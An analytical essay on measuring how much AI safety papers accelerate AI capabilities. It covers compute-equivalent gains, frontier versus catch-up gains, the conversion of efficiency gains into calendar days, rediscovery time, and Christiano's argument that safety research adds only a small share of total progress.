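# Frontier-advancing versus catch-up capability gains from AI safety papers

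## What a capability side effect is and whom it can help

Research meant to make AI systems safer sometimes also makes them more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI worked on the method from 2017 onwards partly as a step towards alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It is now a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

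A capability side effect is an improvement in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call it a "capabilities externality", after the economists' word for an effect on people outside a transaction. In their example, models B and C both score better than model A on a safety metric, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is also more capable in general. C's extra general capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard C's net effect on safety as unclear, because a more intelligent system can avoid accidents more easily but can also do more damage.

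The effect of extra capability depends largely on who receives it. A frontier laboratory is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A follower is one whose best model trails that frontier by months or more. The lag can be fairly short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with freely downloadable parameters took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

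### Expressing a gain in compute

Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test are not the same amount of progress, so comparing techniques requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, chose training compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training a model. Their procedure runs as follows:

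1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the new technique.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A laboratory can then do with 50 units of compute what used to take 100, or it can keep using 100 units and get a model that would otherwise have taken 200. Effective compute describes the second option. It is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gains from better methods and data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses essentially the same definition. The laboratory here has 100 units of compute and 200 of effective compute. Another technique with a gain of 1.5 would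 raise its effective compute to 300 if the two gains multiplied cleanly, though Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task.

Frontier laboratories mostly take the second option. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10. In his example, a twofold gain cuts the cost of a certain coding performance from $10 million to $5 million. He says that companies put all the savings into training smarter models. An efficiency technique that is new to a frontier laboratory is therefore likely to advance the most capable AI, and to reduce costs only incidentally.

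The ratio is only approximate, partly because it can change with scale, and this affects who benefits. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of scale, *f(C)*. The newer method needs only *C/f(C)* units of training compute to match the older method at *C*. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind present language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that they found a gain of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations of training and 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A technique whose gain grows with scale in this way is worth more to whoever trains the larger model.

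### Frontier gains and catch-up gains

A frontier gain is a side effect that lets the most capable developers reach a new capability level sooner. A catch-up gain helps followers reach a level that those developers have already reached. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a similar distinction for the whole industry's progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. There, catch-up progress concerns the time between the first model to reach some capability and a later one that reaches it with less compute. Frontier progress concerns how quickly better algorithms raise the best available capabilities, for a given growth in compute.

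Catch-up progress is the easier of the two to measure, because release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates are enough. An estimate of frontier progress has to imagine what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. Nor is there much reason to expect the two rates to agree. Followers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train on the output of the better models that already exist. (MIRI's estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16 to 60 times a year, against about 3 times in earlier work that covered only the first, general phase of training.)

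The same division applies to the effect of a single paper. Suppose a leader trains with 400 units of compute and already uses an unpublished method that doubles its effective compute, while a follower trains with 100 units and lacks the method. Their effective compute is 800 and 100. If each laboratory's effective compute doubles every six months, the follower is three doublings, or 18 months, behind. A safety team elsewhere then discovers and publishes the method. The leader stays at 800 because it already uses the method. The follower moves to 200, a level it would otherwise have reached six months later, and its lag shrinks from 18 months to 12. The paper therefore produces a six-month catch-up gain and no frontier gain.

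If the method had been new to both, the leader would have gone from 400 to 800 and the follower from 100 to 200. Both would be six months ahead of schedule, with the distance between them unchanged. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyse this second case in detail in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write performance as a function of investment, *p = f(i)*, and treat an efficiency improvement as a rise in *f*. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). When everyone has equal access to the improvement, large investors keep their advantage and still discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread.

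Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that equal access is a strong assumption, because leading companies employ many talented researchers and may keep their own advances private. They also point out that leaders gain less where performance has a ceiling. For example, a better method can barely improve a classifier of handwritten digits that is already right more than 99% of the time, and smaller developers can approach its accuracy.

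Some techniques inherently favour either leading developers or those catching up, regardless of what anyone keeps secret. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a small language model that Microsoft researchers trained on detailed explanations written by larger models. They put its gain at about 10 over a range of benchmarks, but the method needs a better model as a teacher, so it can only help weaker models catch up and cannot improve the largest models in existence. Other techniques, including some ways of prompting a model to reason step by step, work only once a model is large enough, so they are of little use to developers of small models.

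### What counts as a capability

So far "capability" has meant whatever a benchmark measures. People who argue about side effects often mean something else by it, and human-feedback training shows how much the meanings can differ.

OpenAI made InstructGPT, introduced in 2022, by training its language model GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people and then on human feedback. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from published comparisons in which human judges chose between answers. The demonstrations improved the judges' ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and the feedback stage then added more than a 130-fold increase would, for a combined factor of over 3,900. The two stages together took roughly 0.3% of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic because the feedback stage optimises for the judges'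 approval. They still found a gain of more than 130-fold on a few benchmarks, including one that tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

InstructGPT arguably did rather little to help the model solve harder problems, but it made the model much more attractive to users and paying customers. A compute ratio probably cannot reliably measure how large a gain this was. Davidson and colleagues warn that where extra training compute barely improves a score, even a technique with a modest effect will show an enormous compute-equivalent gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists human-feedback training, tools, and the handling of images and sound among the important changes that efficiency figures do not really capture.

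Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. They drew up a worksheet for safety researchers, and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed copy with the full list of general goals that should make an author cautious. Many entries are abilities: prediction, classification, estimating the state of a system, generation, reasoning, planning, research and sequential decision making. Others concern how models learn and how efficiently, such as optimization, supervised and self-supervised learning, data compression, efficiency and scalability. The list also includes recursive self-improvement (a system improving its own design), open-ended goals, internet access, helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear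 instructions.

Those last entries matter for the dispute because a method that makes a model follow instructions better counts as a capability advance on this list, even if the model's mathematics score doesn't change. Hendrycks and Mazeika have a second reason to be suspicious of human-feedback training: users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences may amount to making models smarter. The benchmark results for InstructGPT only partly support this.

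Paul Christiano, who led some of the early human-feedback research at OpenAI, has complained that people use "capabilities" loosely, for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. Under that definition, almost all useful safety work advances capabilities. Companies can't deploy AI in many products because it behaves unreliably or states falsehoods with confidence, so successful research on robustness or honesty has immediate commercial value. Hendrycks does not accept that definition, because a product can become more valuable without becoming more generally capable. In image recognition, for example, training a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs has tended to lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Within truthfulness, Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly class accuracy as a capability, but treat calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and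 honesty (reporting what the model internally represents) as goals for safety research.

The narrower reading has the advantage of being testable, since a researcher can run a method on standard capability benchmarks and see whether the scores change. But the commercial effect should count too. A gain in raw ability brings a given level of capability closer directly, while a gain in usefulness does so by attracting customers and investors, whose money buys compute. This indirect effect is harder to trace to any one paper and may reach laboratories that never adopted the technique.

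### The marginal view and four unknowns

Many researchers think a typical safety paper adds too little to total progress for its capability side effect to matter much. There are two main worries about this view. First, averages can mislead, because a safety researcher may occasionally have an idea that affects capabilities many times more than an ordinary result does. Second, a paper that doesn't advance the frontier may still help developers behind it catch up, and so give more people access to a dangerous capability sooner.

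Which side is right about a given paper depends on four factors. The first is the size of the gain. The second is the rediscovery time, meaning how long after publication others would have found the same technique, or an equally good one, on their own. If the follower in the example above would have found the method within two months anyway, publication cannot bring any capability level forward by more than two months, even though a doubling of effective compute is worth six. The third is who adopts the technique. A method that no developer uses has no direct effect on what AI systems can do, and one that only followers lack has no direct effect on the frontier. Together these three factors determine the calendar-time shift, the number of days by which a given capability level arrives earlier because of the result. The fourth is how much harm each of those days does, which may differ between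 the frontier and catch-up and has to be weighed against the paper's contribution to safety.

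## How to convert an efficiency gain into days

Converting a compute-equivalent gain into days requires knowing how fast effective compute would grow without it. If the leading laboratories normally take a week to raise their effective compute by 5%, a method that raises it by 5% at once puts them about a week ahead of schedule.

### The formula

Let *E(t)* be the effective compute of the leading developers at time *t*, *E*<sub>0</sub> their effective compute today, and *D* the time it takes to double. On an exponential trend,

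*E(t)* = *E*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t/D*</sup>

A new method with a gain of fraction *g* multiplies this by 1 + *g*. For a 5% gain *g* is 0.05, for a twofold gain it is 1, and for a tenfold gain it is 9. Any factor is also a power of two, so the multiplication amounts to adding something to the exponent:

(1 + *g*) × *E*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t/D*</sup> = *E*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(*t* + Δ)/*D*</sup>, where Δ = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *g*)

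The right-hand side is the old curve evaluated at a later date. Developers who adopt the method at time *t* reach the level they would otherwise have reached at *t* + Δ, so Δ is the calendar-time shift. The logarithm is the number of doublings in the gain (0.07 for a 5% gain, 1 for a twofold gain, 3.3 for a tenfold gain), and multiplying by *D* converts doublings into time.

The formula assumes that more effective compute means more capability, but it doesn't depend on the exact relationship, which nobody knows well. It also assumes that developers adopt the method immediately, and that it works as well at their scale as it did in the paper's experiments.

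*D* itself follows from two growth rates. If training compute grows *c*-fold a year, and better software makes each unit of compute go *s* times as far, effective compute grows by *c* × *s*, and

*D* = 12 months × ln 2 / ln(*c* × *s*)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate of *c* = 4.1 for notable AI models. The software rate *s* is much harder to estimate.

### How fast software improves

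The older standard figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper whose first author was Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and it covers only pre-training, the first phase of training. In February 2026, Ho gave a new best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter of about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2x and 50x. This is Ho's personal view, not an official Epoch AI estimate. It is meant to cover the later phases of training too, where reasoning models get much of their ability.

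The interval is wide because the methods are weak. One method picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it, and measures how fast the training compute they needed has fallen. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million.

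The other method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. Ho's 2024 paper, which used this method, assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given moment, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the error could be in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Both methods are also limited because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top of any one benchmark.

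*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Its main estimate of software progress is 6x a year, and two other ways of handling similar data gave 10x and 20x. Several approaches thus put software progress at several-fold a year, but their more exact estimates differ.

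With compute growing 4.1x a year, the formula gives these values:

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | 5% gain | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (low end of Ho's interval) | 8.2x | 8 days | 4.0 months | 13 months |
| 3x (older estimate) | 12.3x | 7 days | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 41x | 5 days | 2.2 months | 7.4 months |
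| 50x (high end of Ho's interval) | 205x | 3 days | 1.6 months | 5.2 months |

The column for a twofold gain is also the doubling time *D*. The uncertainty about software affects the result less than one might expect, because the conversion uses only the logarithm of the growth rate. Across Ho's interval, which spans a factor of 25, the number of days for a twofold gain varies by a factor of about 2.5.

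This conversion assumes that the growth rates of compute and software multiply. They do if a software improvement increases efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports evidence against that for some of the largest past improvements. If a method's benefit grows with compute, some apparent software progress happens only because laboratories are training bigger models. Multiplying the rates may then count some progress twice, and a slowdown in compute growth would also slow software progress.

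The extreme case of no software progress gives a rough bound on the error. Effective compute would then double about every six months, and a 5% gain would be worth 13 days.

The compute figure is also uncertain. The trend is steeper if it includes only the best model at each date, which would make every gain worth somewhat less time. On the other hand, Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If software alone drove progress, at 10x a year, a 5% gain would be worth about 8 days.

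A separate error can come from *g*. Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency gains from several design changes one at a time, and the product of those gains was 21.7. When they combined the changes, the gain was 7.9. At 41x a year, those factors correspond to about 300 and 200 days. A gain reported over a plain baseline may therefore be larger than what the method would add to a frontier laboratory's training recipe, which already contains many other improvements.

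### From benchmark points to days

Many safety papers report a change in a benchmark score but no compute-equivalent gain. These changes can also be converted into days, using the single scale built by Ho and colleagues. They found that the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that rate, a method that adds 0.01 units is worth about a week of progress.

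In their model, a system's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α × (capability − difficulty), where α describes how steeply that benchmark's scores respond to capability. On a benchmark with an α of 3, one extra percentage point for a system that scores 50% corresponds to 0.013 units of capability, or 9 days along the trend. For a system at 90%, where the curve is flatter, the same point corresponds to 0.037 units, or 25 days. These conversions work only if the extra point reflects a general improvement, not a gain on that benchmark alone.

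### What rediscovery does to the shift

The formula assumes that nobody else would ever have found the gain. Usually somebody would have, and from that date onwards progress would be the same with or without the paper.

Suppose a safety team publishes a method with a twofold efficiency gain on 1 January 2027. The leading laboratories have 100 units of effective compute at that point and adopt the method the same day. Other sources of growth double their effective compute every 68 days, as in the 10x row of the table. Without the paper, another group would have found the method 181 days later, on 1 July.

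| Level of effective compute | Date reached with the paper | Date reached without it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 January | 10 March | 68 days |
| 400 | 10 March | 17 May | 68 days |
| 800 | 17 May | 1 July | 45 days |
| 1,600 | 24 July | 24 July | none |

Without the paper, the laboratories would have had about 630 units on the morning of 1 July. The rediscovery would then have doubled that to about 1,270, taking them past 800 in one step, so the paper brought the 800-unit level forward by only 45 days. The laboratories reach every level above 1,270 on the same date with or without the paper.

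If the other group would have found the method by 31 January, the paper brings the level of 200 forward by 30 days and does not change the date of the level of 400. The shift is therefore at most the smaller of the formula's value and the rediscovery time. For capability levels that developers reach after rediscovery, the shift is zero, apart from any due to what they built on the gain in the meantime.

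The rediscovery cap rarely reduces a small gain. A 5% gain is worth about 5 days, and few techniques are so obvious that someone else would publish them within 5 days. For a gain this small, the rediscovery time instead determines how long the 5-day lead lasts, and so whether it still exists when some dangerous capability arrives. The cap can reduce a large gain much more. A tenfold gain would be worth over 7 months without the cap, but only two months if others were two months behind.

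How soon others would find a given technique is largely guesswork, and some people think safety researchers underestimate the time. Conjecture, a London company working on alignment, wrote *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) in reply to Christiano's claim that others would have developed human-feedback training anyway. It warned researchers not to assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. It argued that few machine-learning researchers worked at the cutting edge and that, before ChatGPT, they were under little commercial pressure. Elsewhere in the essay, Conjecture argues against drawing out the hidden abilities of existing models and discusses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By its account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure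 game that ran on language models. Once it was public, laboratories began training models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly.

That history suggests a long rediscovery time for a technique that proved very important. But the small field and weak commercial pressure that Conjecture described belong to the years before ChatGPT. In 2026, a gap of several years seems much less likely for an effective trick that is easy to test, though a method that needs an unusual idea or expensive experiments could still go unnoticed for a long time.

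### Whether a small early push grows

Conjecture's second objection was to the idea that a small gain has a small effect. It argued that progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and that a slight increase in an exponential early on has large consequences later. It illustrated this with a graph of two curves that start close together and drift apart, and a red line that marks the first lethal AI system. The slightly higher curve reaches that line significantly earlier.

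The horizontal distance between the curves determines how much sooner one of them crosses the red line, and it stays constant even as the vertical distance grows. On a trend of 41x a year, a 5% gain at 100 units of effective compute opens a vertical gap of 5 units at first, 205 after one year and about 8,400 after two. But by then the laboratories are also adding units far faster, and they add 8,400 in 5 days. The horizontal gap is therefore 5 days at the start, after one year and after two.

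This holds even if the curve isn't exponential, as long as the speed of progress at any moment depends only on the level already reached. A one-off gain then moves developers forward along the path they were going to follow anyway, and they stay the same number of days ahead. This is true of S-curves, and even of runaway growth in which better AI speeds up AI research, because developers who reach one stage 5 days early also reach the next 5 days early.

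The shift does change when the pace changes for reasons unrelated to the level reached, such as new chip factories opening on a fixed date. If progress speeds up in this way, developers cover the same 5% in less time and the shift shrinks. If software progress rose from 3x to 10x a year, for example, the shift would fall from 7 days to 5. A slowdown lengthens the shift. If software progress then stopped and compute kept growing at 4.1x a year, a 5% gain that had been worth 5 days would be worth 13, provided nobody had rediscovered it by then.

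Conjecture also pointed out that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. They would, but rediscovery limits the total. Suppose safety researchers publish ten papers a year, each with a 5% gain that is new to the frontier, and others would have found each technique within six months. At any moment, about five of those gains are still ahead of the field, and together they advance the frontier by about 24 days. The total stays at 24 days as long as papers keep appearing at that rate. It would be lower if the gains overlap, as the design changes did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. It would be much higher if rediscovery took several years, so Conjecture's doubts about rediscovery are a more serious challenge than its graph.

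### Results that raise the rate of progress

On a steady trend, the shift keeps growing only if a result permanently raises the rate of progress. Conjecture's graph is right for such results. Suppose a new tool makes all later progress 1% faster. A level that was one year away then arrives 3.6 days early, one three years away arrives 11 days early, and one five years away arrives 18 days early. After about 16 months, the tool has brought progress forward by more than a one-off 5% gain would on a trend of 41x a year.

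To have this effect, a result must make later research faster repeatedly, across many projects. Tools that speed up experiments could do this. Examples include software that shows researchers early why a training run is failing, a reliable way to predict a large model's behaviour from a small one, and tests that replace days of human judgement. Safety researchers do build such tools, but most published techniques are improvements to a training recipe, which laboratories adopt once for a one-time gain.

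A tool that speeds up research stops adding to its users' lead once others would have built it anyway, but the lead gained before then remains. Six months of research at a 1% higher speed leaves a lead of nearly two days, even after everyone has the tool.

AI systems are the clearest example of a tool that speeds up AI research. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

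METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central figure.

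If the figure is about right, an ordinary one-off gain now leaves a small lead even after others rediscover the technique, because developers have had slightly better AI assistants in the meantime. If the pace has doubled and AI help supplies 80% of the increase, it supplies 40% of the current pace. If that help built up evenly over a year, having each model 5 days early makes research about 0.5% faster, which adds up to roughly one day over six months. So a paper that moved the frontier by 5 days would leave it roughly one day ahead after rediscovery. This remainder was presumably much smaller in 2023, when language models did little useful research, and it will grow if AI takes over more of the work.

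### A faster pace makes each gain worth less time

The same acceleration makes a new gain worth fewer days, since the industry now makes the same progress in less time. METR's time horizons show the change most directly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

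The conversion formula also works for time horizons, with their doubling time in place of *D*. A 10% increase in a model's time horizon equals 29 days of progress at the historical pace, 25 days at the 2024 pace, and 19 days at the 2025 pace. If the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic applied to time horizons across the industry, the same increase would now equal between 9 and 13 days.

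If each doubling of effective compute still lengthens the horizon by the same factor, gains measured in compute should be worth fewer days, in the same proportion. A twofold gain worth 101 days in 2024 would then have been worth about 74 days in 2025.

Most of the known problems with time horizons affect the horizons themselves more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the result for the 10% gain above by a day or two. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

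Doubling times from different periods are harder to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so they passed through the easier range before then. The older doubling times therefore probably overstate progress in those years, and progress since may have accelerated more than the doubling times indicate.

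The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have concentrated their training. Where answers are harder to check, progress may still be close to the older, slower pace, and a given gain would then bring those abilities forward by more days.

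## Why safety research is expected to be a small share of progress

Converting a gain into days requires an estimate of the gain, which many safety papers don't give. Christiano's defense of the marginal view doesn't require one, because he asks how much of the whole field's progress safety researchers could plausibly account for, without examining any particular paper.

Christiano made the argument in a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a January 2023 post, in reply to a commenter who had urged safety researchers to aim for as few capability side effects as possible. He said that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would probably speed progress up by only about 3%. He called this a rough a priori argument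 and said that people should look at the facts of each case.

### What the estimate assumes

Safety researchers are a small part of the field. The 10% figure is a round number assumed for the sake of argument, not a staff count. Christiano had already made a similar point about himself in *AMA*, his 2021 public question-and-answer session. He said that even if he tried full-time to push the field forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work people would miss if the field went faster.

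Safety researchers are also not trying to make AI more capable. Christiano doubts that people often change the world greatly by accident, because large changes usually take a lot of effort. Asked in the same session how his research might turn out to have done harm, he listed five ways in rough order of plausibility and put hastening dangerous AI last. The assumption that safety researchers aren't pursuing capabilities holds less well for work on robustness and honesty, which Christiano himself expects to solve problems that companies already want to solve. Teams working on those topics do part of a product team's job, which is mostly not true of teams designing tests for deception.

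Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, which Christiano calls crowding effects. If 100 people already work on better training methods, they have presumably taken up the most promising ideas. Ten more people will find some things that the 100 would soon have found anyway.

Finally, a new idea contributes little until someone tests it on a large enough model, and 110 researchers have to share the same compute as 100. Similarly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) says that many copies of an AI system that does research could work in parallel, but only as long as there is compute for them. Safety experiments also use compute, so in a laboratory with a fixed supply they displace some capability experiments. The net effect of a safety team on capability progress may therefore be smaller than Christiano's figure and could even be negative.

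### The estimate as a formula

Suppose that the rate of progress depends on research effort *L*, measured in full-time capability researchers, as follows:

rate of progress ∝ *L*<sup>*k*</sup>

If *k* were 1, then 10% more researchers would mean 10% faster progress. If *k* were 0, extra researchers would make no difference. Christiano gives no formula, but his 3% figure implies a value:

1.10<sup>*k*</sup> = 1.03, so *k* = ln 1.03 / ln 1.10 ≈ 0.31

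This one number covers both the crowding and the shortage of compute. Next, let *s* be the number of safety researchers per capability researcher, and let *e* be how much a safety researcher advances capabilities, relative to someone who does nothing else. Then

speed-up = (1 + *e* × *s*)<sup>*k*</sup> − 1

With 10 safety researchers for every 100 capability researchers, *s* is 0.1. If *e* is 30%, the safety researchers' side effects equal the work of three extra capability researchers, and progress is 0.9% faster. (If the 10% is a share of all researchers, *s* is 0.11 and the speed-up is 1.0%.) Christiano's "less than 1%" implies that a safety researcher advances capabilities less than about a third as much as a capability researcher does. A third seems high for many topics, because it would mean that ten people who design tests for deception advance capabilities about as much as three people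 who work only on capabilities.

Since both inputs are guesses, it helps to see how the speed-up changes with them, keeping *s* at 0.1:

| *k* | *e* = 10% | *e* = 30% | *e* = 100% | *e* = 300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.31 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10% | 30% |

Changing *k* alone is unlikely to overturn the argument. It can exceed 1 only if researchers become more productive as their numbers grow, and even at 1, safety researchers with an *e* of 30% speed up progress by just 3%. *e* has no such limit. If safety researchers' ideas were good enough that each contributed three times as much as a capability researcher, progress would speed up by 8.5% even at Christiano's *k*.

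Research budgets offer a rough check on *k*. In a standard economic model, research output is proportional to labour<sup>*a*</sup> × compute<sup>1−*a*</sup>, and a laboratory that divides its budget optimally spends a share *a* on researchers. If it spends 70% on compute, *a* is 0.3, close to the value that Christiano's figure implies. Crowding would push *k* below *a*, and so would a strict shortage of chips, since in the extreme case adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track compute's share of their AI research spending as a sign of how far they have automated the work. That share would also give outsiders some evidence about *k*, estimates of which now rest mainly on Christiano's judgement.

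A 0.9% speed-up from everyone working on safety combined brings a capability level that is one year away forward by 3.3 days. If they published a hypothetical 1,000 papers in that year, the average paper would account for about five minutes. The earlier example of ten safety papers a year, each with a 5% gain that is new to the frontier, was far more pessimistic. Those papers would be worth 48 days a year before any allowance for rediscovery, so if that example is realistic, Christiano's estimate is wrong.

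### Whether small accelerations add up

Christiano's figure already adds up the accelerations from all safety research within a given year, assuming that one researcher in ten works on safety and that none of them takes any care. Conjecture's objection that small accelerations add up is therefore not a problem for that figure, though it is a fair criticism of a researcher who looks only at one paper. If a thousand people each speed up progress by five minutes, each can correctly conclude that their own five minutes doesn't matter and still overlook the total.

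The days gained add up over several years. At 0.9%, a capability level ten years away would arrive about a month early. If others would have found every result within six months, the lead would instead level off at under two days. The actual lead is probably between these two figures, because *k* already includes some allowance for duplicated work, and also applying a full rediscovery limit would count some of that work twice.

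The total would also rise if safety research became a larger part of the field. If it grew to 30% of all researchers, with *k* and *e* unchanged, and none of the safety researchers would otherwise have done AI research, progress would be 3.8% faster than without them. But if they would otherwise have worked on capabilities, progress would be about 7% slower, because every 30 safety researchers would contribute only as much to capabilities as nine capability researchers. Christiano's comparison assumes that the safety researchers would otherwise do no AI research at all, which probably overstates the acceleration from people who had other offers from AI companies.

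### Whether safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas

Using a head count means assuming that every researcher is equally likely to have an important idea. A commenter in the same 2023 discussion disputed this, saying that some of the most valuable ideas seemed to come from people concerned with safety. The commenter argued that these people were unusually able to picture what very advanced AI would be like, and unusually willing to look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers". The commenter's main example was Christiano's own work on human feedback.

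Christiano agreed that safety researchers had plenty of interesting ideas, but he thought most of them were irrelevant to progress. Capability researchers had plenty of clever ideas too, and he thought the field had persistently overrated cleverness compared with spending money on larger models. In his view, safety-minded people had accelerated AI almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They cared about safety but were deliberately pursuing what they expected to be a big capability advance, so he did not count the acceleration as a side effect.

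The GPT-3 example supports Christiano's view of safety papers, but it also shows that a few people with an unusual and correct belief about AI can have far more influence than their numbers suggest. Ideas are also an important source of progress alongside scale. If compute grows 4.1x a year and software progress is 10x, as in Ho's best guess, better methods and data account for about 62% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Christiano guessed in 2021 that AI was about ten tenfold improvements short of human-level intelligence, about half from hardware and the rest from software, though he called the number "pretty made-up". His reply therefore depends on the narrower claim that the ideas that mattered were rarely by-products of safety research.

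A participant in the 2021 session, probably METR founder Beth Barnes, had put the objection more generally. If people worried about AI safety are broadly right, they are probably right about some important things that other machine-learning researchers have surprisingly wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. The participant also thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else. Barnes's prediction from that session came up again in a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong.

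Jurkovic, an AI researcher, wrote that Barnes's prediction that the safety researchers of 2021 would considerably accelerate AI capabilities seemed to have held up. Jurkovic thought this was because safety researchers had done a fairly small part of all capability work, but a much larger part of the work by people who took artificial general intelligence seriously. By 2025 taking it seriously was common in the laboratories and among machine-learning researchers, so Jurkovic expected each additional person who took up safety work to cause much less acceleration, but acknowledged that the case was not clear-cut.

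One objection was that safety researchers had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had produced a huge share of the past decade's progress, though founding a company is not an effect of a paper's content. Another was that much of the acceleration comes from people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like, rather than accepting a fashionable idea, and so give everyone else a conceptual roadmap. The commenter who raised this second objection said that most machine-learning researchers still did not take recursive self-improvement seriously, whereas Anthropic's staff did, and that this had helped the company catch up from far behind. The same commenter thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration, perhaps by giving companies a clear measure of progress to aim at.

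Roadmaps and measures are a problem for the share-of-effort argument because they can affect everyone's work at once. An idea that made each of 100 capability researchers 3% more productive would speed up progress by 0.9%, as much as the combined side effects of all ten safety researchers in the main example. If one of the ten had that idea, the group's effect on progress would double.

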